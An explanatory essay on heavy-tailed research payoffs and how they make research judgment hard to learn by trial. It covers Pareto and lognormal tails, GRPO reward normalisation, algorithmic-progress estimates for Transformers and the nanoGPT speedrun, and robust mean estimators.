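# Heavy-tailed research payoffs and learning research judgment from rare breakthroughs

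## What research judgment is, and what makes a payoff distribution heavy-tailed

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell, before doing the work, which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists have always needed it because nobody can try everything. AI systems now need it too, because they write research proposals and code and run the experiments, sometimes with little human help. Such a system can test many more ideas than a human laboratory can, but it still has to choose among them because every test takes computing time.

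One way to teach a system to choose research ideas is to try many of them, measure what each one yields, and adjust the system toward whatever worked. This is difficult because most ideas yield little or nothing and a few yield most of the total. The system therefore learns from many failures, some small gains and, rarely, an enormous one.

Published definitions of research taste differ in breadth. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI models against human experts, includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It separates these from implementation, which covers coding, debugging and running experiments. The model being evaluated only describes experiments in words, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports back, so strong coding skills can't make up for poor ideas. However, the test fixes the research problem in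 advance, so it doesn't measure the choice of problem, which may be the larger part of taste. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact.

### Judges, proposers and what they learn from

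Judging and proposing are separate skills, and different models can have them. A judge scores or compares ideas before anyone tries them, and a proposer generates the ideas. Tong and colleagues built a judge that takes the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predicts which has more citations. They also built a proposer that takes one paper and suggests a follow-up. They then used the judge to train the proposer. The proposer writes several ideas, and the judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, whether narrowly or by a wide margin.

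Either kind of model can learn by imitation, which trains it to prefer the ideas that experienced researchers prefer, or by outcome training, which trains it on how the ideas turned out. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used outcome training to build a judge in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs to identify the method that won on more benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach, using 11,488 pairs drawn from 724 public leaderboards.

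The case for training a model on outcomes is that a model trained to imitate experts also learns their mistakes, which can be large. Wen and colleagues asked panels of five specialists to predict the better performer in each of 45 pairs of language-processing methods, and the majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The set was small and deliberately hard, so this result does not measure expert judgment in general, but it does show that agreement with experts can be a poor training target.

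Some measured outcomes also reflect opinion. A citation count adds up the decisions of other researchers, who may follow fashion. Zhong and colleagues score a model by how closely its proposals match the papers a research community published the next year, which rewards agreement with human choices whether or not those choices were good. To check for overlooked merit, they asked experts to rate proposals blind. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, but these ratings are also opinions.

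The payoff of an idea is its eventual value in some stated unit, such as training compute saved, benchmark gain or citations. The unit matters because some units cap the payoff. A test score stops at 100%, so no idea can beat a decent baseline by a factor of a thousand, whereas compute savings and citations have no such ceiling.

### Heavy tails

Adult heights roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Values cluster around the mean, and the probability of a value falls extremely fast as you move further above it. Only about one value in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above the mean. If research payoffs followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation one fifth of the mean, the best 2% of ideas would hold about 3% of the total value, and a funder who missed all of them would lose little.

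In a heavy-tailed distribution very large values are still rare, but they are common enough to make up much of the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. If x_min is the smallest payoff, the chance that a payoff X exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance of a payoff above x by 2^α, whatever the value of x. With α = 1.3, about 41% of the ideas with payoffs above 10 also have payoffs above 20, and the same fraction of those with payoffs above 1,000 also exceed 2,000. Under a bell curve, this fraction shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises.

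The mean of a Pareto distribution is α·x_min / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or below. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean and the basis of most error bars, is infinite when α is 2 or less. Any real list of payoffs has a finite average, even when the distribution's mean is infinite. But *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey by the physicist Mark Newman, explains that in this case the average varies so much between samples that one sample's average is not a reliable guide to another's. When α is between 1 and 2, sample averages do approach a finite mean as the sample grows, but slowly and with large jumps.

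How much of the total do the best ideas hold? The fraction of ideas that pay more than x is p = (x_min / x)^α. The share of the total value that those ideas hold is (x_min / x)^(α − 1), which falls more slowly as x grows, because each idea that remains is worth more. Eliminating x between the two expressions gives

share held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

This formula holds for α above 1. Newman's survey uses α for the tail index plus one, so its version of the formula looks different. With α = 1.3, the top 2% of ideas hold about 40% of all value, and with α = 1.1, they hold about 70%. The table gives the median and the mean as multiples of the smallest payoff.

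| Tail index α | Median payoff | Mean payoff | Share held by the top 2% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 70% | infinite |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 41% | infinite |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 14% | infinite |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 7% | finite |

The median payoff hardly changes from row to row, although the mean does. At α = 1.1 the median payoff is 1.9 and the mean is 11, which only about 7% of ideas reach. Someone who looked at a handful of ordinary ideas from each row would have trouble telling the rows apart.

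The largest payoff also grows with the number of ideas tried, roughly as n^(1/α) for n ideas. At α = 1.3, trying ten times as many ideas makes the best one about six times as good. Under a bell curve, going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the expected maximum only from about 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A heavy tail therefore makes wide searching attractive and makes the average idea a poor summary of what a search is worth.

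Real data seldom follow the Pareto formula over their whole range. In Newman's survey, the fit for citations to scientific papers, with a tail index of about 2, covers only papers with at least 100 citations. Newman also warns that other skewed distributions may fit as well or better. The main alternative is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply, as they might if an idea must be correct, workable and useful at scale to succeed. All its moments, including the variance, are finite, yet it can be just as top-heavy. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the top 2% of ideas hold about 48% of the total, more than in the Pareto case with α = 1.3. So learning from rare successes can be difficult even when the variance is finite.

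### Learning by trial, and GRPO

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. The trainer samples several answers, gives each one a score, called the reward, and changes the model's internal numbers slightly so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. For a proposer, the answers are ideas, and each idea's reward comes from the result of running it.

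Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built this full loop in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They asked a model for ways to improve one of two AI training recipes. An automated system turned each idea into code, ran the experiment and returned the measured performance as the reward. Ideas whose code failed got a reward of zero. For one of the recipes, each round tested 128 ideas in parallel on 1,024 graphics processors, so outcome training can take a lot of computing power even when each experiment is small.

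The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the model produces a group of outputs, and each output receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

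Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6.

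If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update is set exactly by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G for k successes among G attempts. The update is strongest when half the attempts succeed. Learning from rare successes therefore takes many attempts. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight contains no success about two times in three. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a problem needs a group of 69 for the update to reach 95% of the strength it would have with unlimited attempts, compared with 11 for a problem that the model solves half the time.

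Researchers dispute whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division favours questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because a small standard deviation produces large advantages. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division. Dividing also removes the scale of the payoffs from research ideas, an effect that isn't visible when rewards are only right or wrong. If one idea in a group saves an hour of computing and the rest save nothing, the advantages are identical to those in a group of the same size where one idea saves a thousand hours and the rest save nothing.

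### A safe idea and a bold idea

Suppose a safe idea saves 1 day of computing with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, so its mean payoff is 0.5 days. A bold idea saves 200 days with probability 0.005 and otherwise nothing, so its mean payoff is 1 day. The bold idea's mean payoff is twice as high, but it fails 199 times out of 200. When it succeeds, it is a breakthrough, meaning an idea whose payoff lies in the far tail of the distribution, many times that of a typical successful idea.

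This is a simplified stand-in for a heavy tail. No payoff exceeds 200, so the variance is finite, and real ideas do not come in two kinds with known odds. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and any trouble a learner has with these two ideas comes only from the rarity and size of the payoffs, not from infinite variance.

The argument that heavy tails make research judgment hard to learn has three parts. First, estimates become noisy, because the measured average payoff of a set of ideas depends mostly on whether the set happens to include a breakthrough. Second, positive examples are scarce, so the learner has to work out what breakthroughs have in common from a handful of cases, and even a very large number of failures helps only a little. Third, the learner comes to favor safe ideas, because they supply nearly all the successes it sees.

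The tilt toward caution is the most contestable of these claims. Maximising average reward doesn't in itself favour caution, and a learner that knew the true averages would always pick the bold idea, which averages 1.0 rather than 0.5. If there is a tilt, it must come from learning on a limited number of trials, from the way the algorithm rescales rewards, or from some feature of the trials themselves. Si and colleagues did see something similar. Over training, the average reward of the proposed ideas rose, the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend, and the model converged on a few simple ideas. But their rewards were a test accuracy and the reciprocal of an error measure, neither of which had much room for a heavy tail, and they suspect the pattern arose because complicated ideas more often led to code that failed and scored zero.

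## How unequal the payoffs of research ideas are

How much a heavy tail hinders a learner depends on how heavy it is. Researchers have now measured some of the payoffs in AI research, mostly as compute-equivalent gains. A new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 if it matches an old method's performance with a third of the computing.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of language models that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their figure combines the effects of all innovations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to divide that gain among particular innovations and attributed most of what they could explain to two of them.

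### Most changes to the Transformer gave small gains

They relied mainly on ablation experiments, in which researchers swap one part of a system for an older version and see how much worse the system gets. They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which had 3.6 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. They changed one component at a time, tried several learning rates for each version, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach a fixed loss, the model's error in predicting text.

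The largest efficiency gain, 1.87×, came from normalizing the network's internal signals before each attention layer instead of after it. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, the standard rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.67×. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. The choice among three common learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

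The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 predicts a gain of 3.55×, but a Transformer with all four was only 1.33× as efficient as one with none. For the whole path from an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to a modern Transformer, the product is 21.7× and the measured gain is 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because nothing else in the car fits it, so the swap exaggerates the newer engine's contribution. One-at-a-time tests can therefore overstate every payoff.

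Some innovations are hard to test in small models, so Gundlach and colleagues estimated their gains from other studies. They put the gain at about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word; up to about 1.7× for better tokenizers, which split text into units; and up to 3× for better training data. Together these multiply to about 10×. Multiplying by the 7.9× as well gives about 76×, which is still far short of 22,000×.

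### The Transformer's payoff depends on the scale of the test

To find the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−a)

Here C is the compute used, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as C^0.39, so it increases by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in C.

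In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9× at a high loss to 29× at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves gives about 77× at the computing budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and 352× for the switch to an early Transformer at 2023 budgets.

The other large gain came from a change in how developers divide a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most extra computing go into size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla after their model. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the benefit of this change, which gives about 1.2× at 10^20 arithmetic operations, 3.7× at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18× at 10^24.

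Multiplying 352 by 3.7, and then by 2.6 for everything else they counted, gives a total of roughly 3,400×, close to their own figure of 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, and on a log scale the move from LSTMs to Transformers makes up 72% of the total and Chinchilla scaling another 16%. The total was 6,930× in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and fell to 3,360× in a later revision.

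An idea's place in the tail therefore depends on the scale at which someone measures it. A researcher who tested Chinchilla scaling at 10^20 operations would have seen a 20% improvement and classed it with small gains like those from activation functions. The Transformer would have looked like a large success even in tiny models, but a gain of 8× there is a very different training signal from the 352× at larger scale. Gains can also shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers and found that the best beat AdamW by 1.4× in models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion.

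The 352× figure is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the compute levels to which the paper extends its results. In the paper's own checks, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, produced totals from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in all these variations, so the ranking looks much more reliable than the 352× figure.

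The list of innovations may also be wrong in places. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10^22 operations in one study and 20× at 10^20 in the other. If the 7× figure is right, the Transformer's share of the logarithmic total falls from 72% to about 63%.

Data is a bigger omission. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han took one model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. At 10^19 operations, the newer text was worth 12.0× and the newer recipes 3.7× on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. All the recipes were Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the Transformer itself, the largest idea on Gundlach's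 list. It suggests that a good part of the progress since the Transformer has come from collecting and filtering text. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

### Many small gains in the nanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a public competition, gives a very different picture. Entrants try to find the fastest way to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 processors. They can't change the training text, and they must run their code often enough to show that it reliably reaches the target. Each record builds on the previous one, and the code is public.

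METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by March 2026, which brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes, runs and checks its own experiments. That system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. The total speedup is now about 35×.

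Muon, a new optimizer, has the best claim to be a breakthrough. It alters each update to the network's weight matrices so that no direction of change dominates the others. Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The table uses Jordan's times to compare it with the four records that brought larger speedups.

| Change | Minutes, before and after | Speedup | Share of total log gain | Share of all minutes saved |
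|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× | 10% | 31% |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× | 7% | 15% |
| Four changes to embeddings, activation and normalization | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47× | 11% | 16% |
| New skip connections and other adjustments | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32× | 8% | 6% |
| FlexAttention library | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43× | 10% | 5% |

These five records, out of more than eighty, account for 45% of the logarithmic gain. The gains are unequal, but no record comes close to the Transformer's 72%, and four of the five are not what most people would call breakthroughs. METR graded each record by how hard its idea was to see. The records it graded shallow or moderate together gave a speedup of about 21×, and all the deeper ideas, including Muon, multiplied that by about 1.5×, for a total of 31× by March 2026. The grades are one analyst's judgments,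 made with help from an AI coding tool, and they may understate the work behind some of the shallow records. For example, adopting FlexAttention took little more than switching to a newly released library, but writing that library took substantial work that the leaderboard doesn't count.

Progress has become more even over time. In a follow-up in July, METR (2026) found that the records after number 19 had cut the time by 57%, and that none contributed more than 8%. The average was about 1.3% per record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes part of this progress in 2025, when the time fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds after staying nearly level for half a year.

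The speedrun does not show that the tail in AI research is thin. The competition began with a Transformer, so its records exclude the largest payoff on Gundlach's list. Its models are also small and train in minutes, so it can't reveal ideas that help only at scale. And METR chose the speedrun for its study partly because its progress is regular, which made the returns to effort easier to estimate. Its gains are therefore likely to be steadier than those in AI research generally.

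### Logarithms, minutes and money

The last two columns of the table differ because they measure payoff in different units. Tuning the learning rate and adopting FlexAttention brought the same proportional speedup, but tuning the learning rate saved 13.6 minutes and FlexAttention saved 2.2, because the tuning came earlier, when runs took longer.

Order matters even more with large gains. Suppose a developer applies the three factors in Gundlach's total one after another, and credits each with the computing it saves. If the Transformer comes first, it removes 99.7% of the original cost and leaves almost nothing for the others. If it comes last, the others have already removed 90%, and it gets credit for the remaining 10%. Logarithms give the same share in either order, which makes them the natural choice for dividing up past progress. (They do so only if the gains really multiply, and the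 ablations found that gains from small changes fall well short of that.)

Logarithms also make a tail look thinner. Let G be the logarithm of an idea's gain, and suppose it follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, so that P(G > g) = e^(−λg). The gain itself is M = e^G, and

P(M > m) = m^(−λ)

which is a Pareto distribution with tail index λ. So one researcher can call the payoffs light-tailed and another can call them heavy-tailed, and both can be right about the same ideas. The tail index here is one divided by the average logarithmic gain. For the speedrun since record 19, this would give an index of about 75, nowhere near the range in which rare successes dominate.

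The right unit for measuring a payoff depends on what the payoff is for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, frequently of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2×, and once in a while of about 10×. On a training run that costs $100 million, a 1.2× idea gives a result that would otherwise have cost $120 million, so it is worth $20 million. A 10× idea is worth $900 million, or 45 times as much. The ratio between the two ideas is about 13 to 1 if they are measured in logarithms, and about 5 to 1 if they are measured by the share of the bill each one saves (17% against 90%). The payoffs that a system learns from would therefore have a different tail depending on which of these measures its designers chose as the reward.

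*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that quotes Amodei's remarks, doubts that such gains can add up as he suggests. Amodei guessed that efficiency now improves about fourfold each year, which the essay takes to imply a total of at least 3,000× over seven years of work on Transformers. The essay estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself since 2018 total under 10×, excluding the Transformer and its correct tuning. Its author suspects that some of Amodei's multipliers only restore efficiency lost when a company moves to more or newer chips. The author says they have no experience training language models, and Amodei's evidence is private, so the frequency of 10× ideas inside companies remains unknown.

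### One breakthrough or many refinements

Muon's 7% share also depends on what counts as part of the idea. A week after the Muon record, improvements to Muon set another, cutting the training time from 24.9 minutes to 22.3. A later record spread Muon's extra calculations across the processors and cut the time from 15.2 minutes to 13.1. If all three records count, Muon sped up training by about 1.63× and its share of the logarithmic gain doubles to 14%.

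It is just as hard to separate Muon from the work that led to it. Jordan traces many of its design choices to experiments in an earlier speedrun for image recognition. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested a key step, which was to use a quick approximation, the Newton–Schulz iteration, for the matrix calculation that Muon needs. Jordan writes that the optimizer would have been too slow to be useful with the exact calculation. So a learner that had to assign a payoff to the original idea, before the approximation, would arguably have to give it zero.

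Muon has done better outside the speedrun than its 7% suggests. METR notes that developers have used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. None of the five changes in the table stands out much by its speedup alone, but later adoption set Muon apart. This is some evidence that a breakthrough's full payoff can come long after the experiment that first measured it, and be measured in a different unit.

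The same question applies to the Transformer, on a larger scale. The 352× figure comes from comparing an LSTM with a Transformer whose settings researchers have had years to improve. Gundlach and colleagues found few studies of how best to scale LSTMs, and they concede that a thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Some of an idea's apparent payoff may therefore come from the attention it received afterwards.

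### The ideas that failed

Leaderboards leave out the ideas that failed. METR interviewed two of the speedrun's most prolific contributors, who said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One spent about 20 hours tinkering before finding the first sign of an improvement for a single record, and about 20 more hours on dead ends around a different record. Nobody recorded how many ideas this involved, so we can't use the speedrun to estimate what share of ideas succeed.

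In his autoresearch project, Andrej Karpathy, whose code was the speedrun's starting point, let an AI agent edit the training program of nanochat, a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept the 20 or so that helped. Together these reduced the project's main measure by about 11%. nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines that measure as the time needed to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

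The payoffs here are extremely unequal even though nothing like a breakthrough occurred. Only about 3% of the changes contributed anything. Even if those 20 changes had contributed equally, the top 2% of all changes would hold 70% of the gain. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1 gives the same share, so a concentration figure alone can't distinguish the two cases. But they differ in how far a learner can trust the average payoff. With 20 equal successes in 700 trials, the average is uncertain by only about 22%, and another 700 trials would probably give a similar answer. With a true tail index of 1.1, the average could change severalfold. A high failure rate makes positive examples scarce, but averages become unreliable only when some payoffs are also very large.

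Success is rarer when ideas have to be new. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports on two AI agents that made about 10,000 training runs in a version of the speedrun where entrants may change little besides the optimizer. The agents cut the human record of 2,990 training steps by 2%, to 2,930, mainly by combining and tuning known methods. In one phase every idea had to pass a novelty check, and none of those ideas beat the baseline. Some may have been better than their results suggest, because the agents didn't always retune the learning rate for a new optimizer, and Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped promising directions too early.

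Human proposals often do badly too when someone else tests them. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested many published changes to the Transformer in a single shared setting and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*). Most of the changes that did help were either minor or came from people who had used the same code as Narang's team. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which many LSTM variants brought little benefit. Published speedups of new optimizers over AdamW ranged from 1.4× to 2×, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* attributes much of this to comparisons in which AdamW was poorly tuned.

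The ideas in these studies had already passed their inventors' own tests, and most had appeared in papers, so the failure rate among all ideas is presumably higher. Complete records of trials, including failures, are easier to find outside AI research, for instance in the product experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing.

### Citations and patents

Citations and patents provide much longer lists than AI research does. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of Citation Distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The results from different fields fell on nearly the same curve, a lognormal with a log variance of about 1.3. In such a distribution, the top 2% of papers receive about 18% of the citations and the top 10% receive about 44%.

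The money that inventions earn is more concentrated. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight datasets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% accounted for between 48% and 93% of total returns across the datasets. If the returns followed a Pareto distribution, these shares would correspond to tail indices of about 1.5 and 1.03.

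Research payoffs may not follow a Pareto distribution. When Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel asked the owners of long-lived German patents what the patents were worth, a lognormal distribution fitted the answers best. For citations the choice is disputed, since Newman's survey fits a Pareto tail to the most-cited papers. The two distributions are hard to tell apart over most of their range. Under the lognormal fitted to citations, about 1 paper in 200 gets more than ten times the mean, compared with 1 in 400 under a Pareto distribution with the same mean and Newman's index of about 2. The Pareto predicts more papers above a hundred times the mean, about 1 in 40,000 compared with 1 in 500,000 under the lognormal.

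Distinguishing a Pareto distribution from a lognormal one requires at least tens of thousands of comparable ideas. Citation databases have that many, but the speedrun has about eighty, all of them successes, and Gundlach's list has about ten. For AI research, the choice between the two distributions is therefore more an assumption than a finding, and any estimate of the gain from a tenfold wider search depends heavily on it.

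## Estimating the worth of ideas when a few results dominate the average

A system that decides where to search has to compare kinds of ideas, such as new optimizers and changes to the learning rate. The natural way to compare them is to try many ideas of each kind and average their payoffs. When payoffs are heavy-tailed, the system may have to try a very large number of ideas before the averages reliably show which kind is better, even if it measures every payoff perfectly.

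### Measurement error and real differences

An average of test results can mislead because of measurement error. Two training runs with the same code usually end at slightly different losses because they start from different random numbers, so part of any measured gain is luck. The average can also mislead because ideas of the same kind differ in worth, and a sample may contain more or fewer good ones than usual.

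Suppose a learner tries n ideas of one kind and tests each of them m times. Let V_ideas be the variance of the true payoffs and V_test the variance of a single measurement around the true payoff. The variance of the overall average is

V_ideas / n + V_test / (n · m)

The square root of the estimate's variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Repeating the tests shrinks only the part of the variance due to measurement error.

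In the example from the first section, a safe idea saves 1 day of computing half the time, and a bold idea saves 200 days once in 200 tries. The variance of the true payoffs is 0.25 for safe ideas and 199 for bold ones. Suppose each test also has a measurement error of about 1 day, and the learner tests 100 ideas of each kind once. The standard error of the average payoff is then 0.11 days for safe ideas and 1.414 days for bold ones. Perfect tests would cut the error for safe ideas by more than half, to 0.05 days, but would barely change the error for bold ones, which would be 1.411 days.

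The error of 1.41 days is almost three times the true gap between the two kinds, which is 0.5 days. Any estimate from 100 bold trials will be off by at least 1 day, because each breakthrough adds 2 days to the average. The average can therefore only be 0, 2, 4 or a higher even number, and the true value is 1. The usual error bar can also be misleading, because a sample without a breakthrough has no variation and so gets an error bar of zero.

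Reducing the standard error to 0.25 days takes 4 trials of safe ideas and about 3,200 of bold ones. Si and colleagues' system, which tested 128 ideas in each round, would need 25 rounds of only bold ideas. Even then, there would be about a 2% chance that the bold ideas looked no better than the safe ones.

To estimate the average worth of bold ideas, a learner should therefore test many ideas once rather than a few ideas repeatedly. With 1,000 tests, trying 100 bold ideas ten times each gives a standard error of 1.41 days, while trying 1,000 bold ideas once each gives 0.45 days. Repeating a test makes sense when someone needs to know whether one particular idea works.

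### How slowly the average settles

For a Pareto distribution with a tail index α between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, so the formula above no longer applies. We can instead roughly estimate the size of the error, starting from the largest of n payoffs, which grows approximately as n^(1/α).

The smaller payoffs add a similar amount of variation. If B is the typical size of the largest payoff, the variance of the payoffs below B grows as B^(2 − α), so the sum of n of them varies by roughly √(n · B^(2 − α)). Substituting B ∝ n^(1/α) makes this proportional to n^(1/α) as well. The total is therefore uncertain by about n^(1/α), and the average by

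n^(1/α) / n = n^−(1 − 1/α)

If the variance is finite, the error in the average of n results shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. With a heavier tail, whose index α is between 1 and 2, halving the error takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times the data.

| Tail index α | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as much | 100 billion times as much |
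| 1.3 | 20 times | 22,000 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| above 2 | 4 times | 100 times |

The errors are also lopsided. Most samples contain none of the rare, very large payoffs that raise the true mean, so their averages are too low, while the occasional sample that includes one has an average that is far too high.

A lognormal distribution has finite variance, so it follows the last row of the table, but its error can start out so large that a good estimate still takes many ideas. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the payoff, reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean takes 100 · (e^(s²) − 1) ideas. This is about 270 papers for the distribution that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano fitted to citations, and about 5,400 ideas when s = 2. The bold kind of idea in the example needs about 19,900 for the same precision.

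### Estimators that resist extreme values

Statisticians have designed alternatives to the plain average that are less sensitive to a single huge value. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys them. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) applies three of them to the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. In research, each option could be a kind of idea.

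The median of means divides the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. It can be far off only if at least half the block averages are far off, which becomes very unlikely as the number of blocks grows. The truncated mean leaves out any payoff above a limit that rises with the number of trials. The trimmed mean's limits are based on the data. Lugosi and Mendelson's version uses half the results to set an upper and a lower limit, then replaces any value in the other half that lies beyond a limit with that limit.

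The ordinary average of a set of payoffs is the number y for which the differences X − y, taken over every payoff X, add up to zero. Olivier Catoni's estimator multiplies each difference by a constant, applies a function that grows only logarithmically, and finds the y that makes the results add up to zero. A very large payoff still raises the estimate, but much less than in proportion to its size.

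All of these methods guard against rare large errors. Suppose we estimate the mean from n payoffs with standard deviation σ, and accept a chance δ that the estimate misses by more than some margin. If we know only that the variance is finite, the best general margin for the plain average is σ/√(nδ). The margin for the robust estimators is a constant times σ · √(log(1/δ)/n), which grows far more slowly as δ shrinks. With a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 and a large sample, the margin is about 32 times σ/√n for the plain average and about 4 times σ/√n for Catoni's estimator.

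But these methods have a weakness when applied to research payoffs. Suppose 3,200 trials of the bold kind contain 16 evenly spread breakthroughs, so the plain average is exactly right. The table gives each method's estimate with a failure chance of 5%, assuming the learner knows the true variance where a method requires it.

| Estimator | Estimated payoff in days (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.0 |
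| Catoni's estimator | 0.95 |
| Truncated mean | 0.8 |
| Median of means, 24 blocks | 0 or 1.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 |

The truncated mean discards any breakthrough in the first 600 trials because its limit is below 200 days until then. The median of means uses blocks of about 133 ideas, and roughly half of the blocks contain no breakthrough, so the estimate depends on how the 16 breakthroughs are spread across them. The trimmed mean sets its upper limit at about the 27th-largest value in half the sample. That half contains only about 8 breakthroughs, so the limit is zero.

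These results are consistent with the guarantees. The bold kind has a standard deviation of 14 days, so even after 3,200 trials the median of means guarantees only an error below about 2.4 days. An estimate of zero is well within that margin, but it would lead a learner to abandon the better kind of idea.

Catoni's estimator needs the variance in advance, which is a serious limitation because a learner that knew the variance of the bold kind would already know much of what it was trying to find out. The median of means doesn't need the variance, but like Catoni's estimator, it depends on the chosen failure chance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, without further assumptions, no single estimator can give this kind of guarantee at every confidence level.

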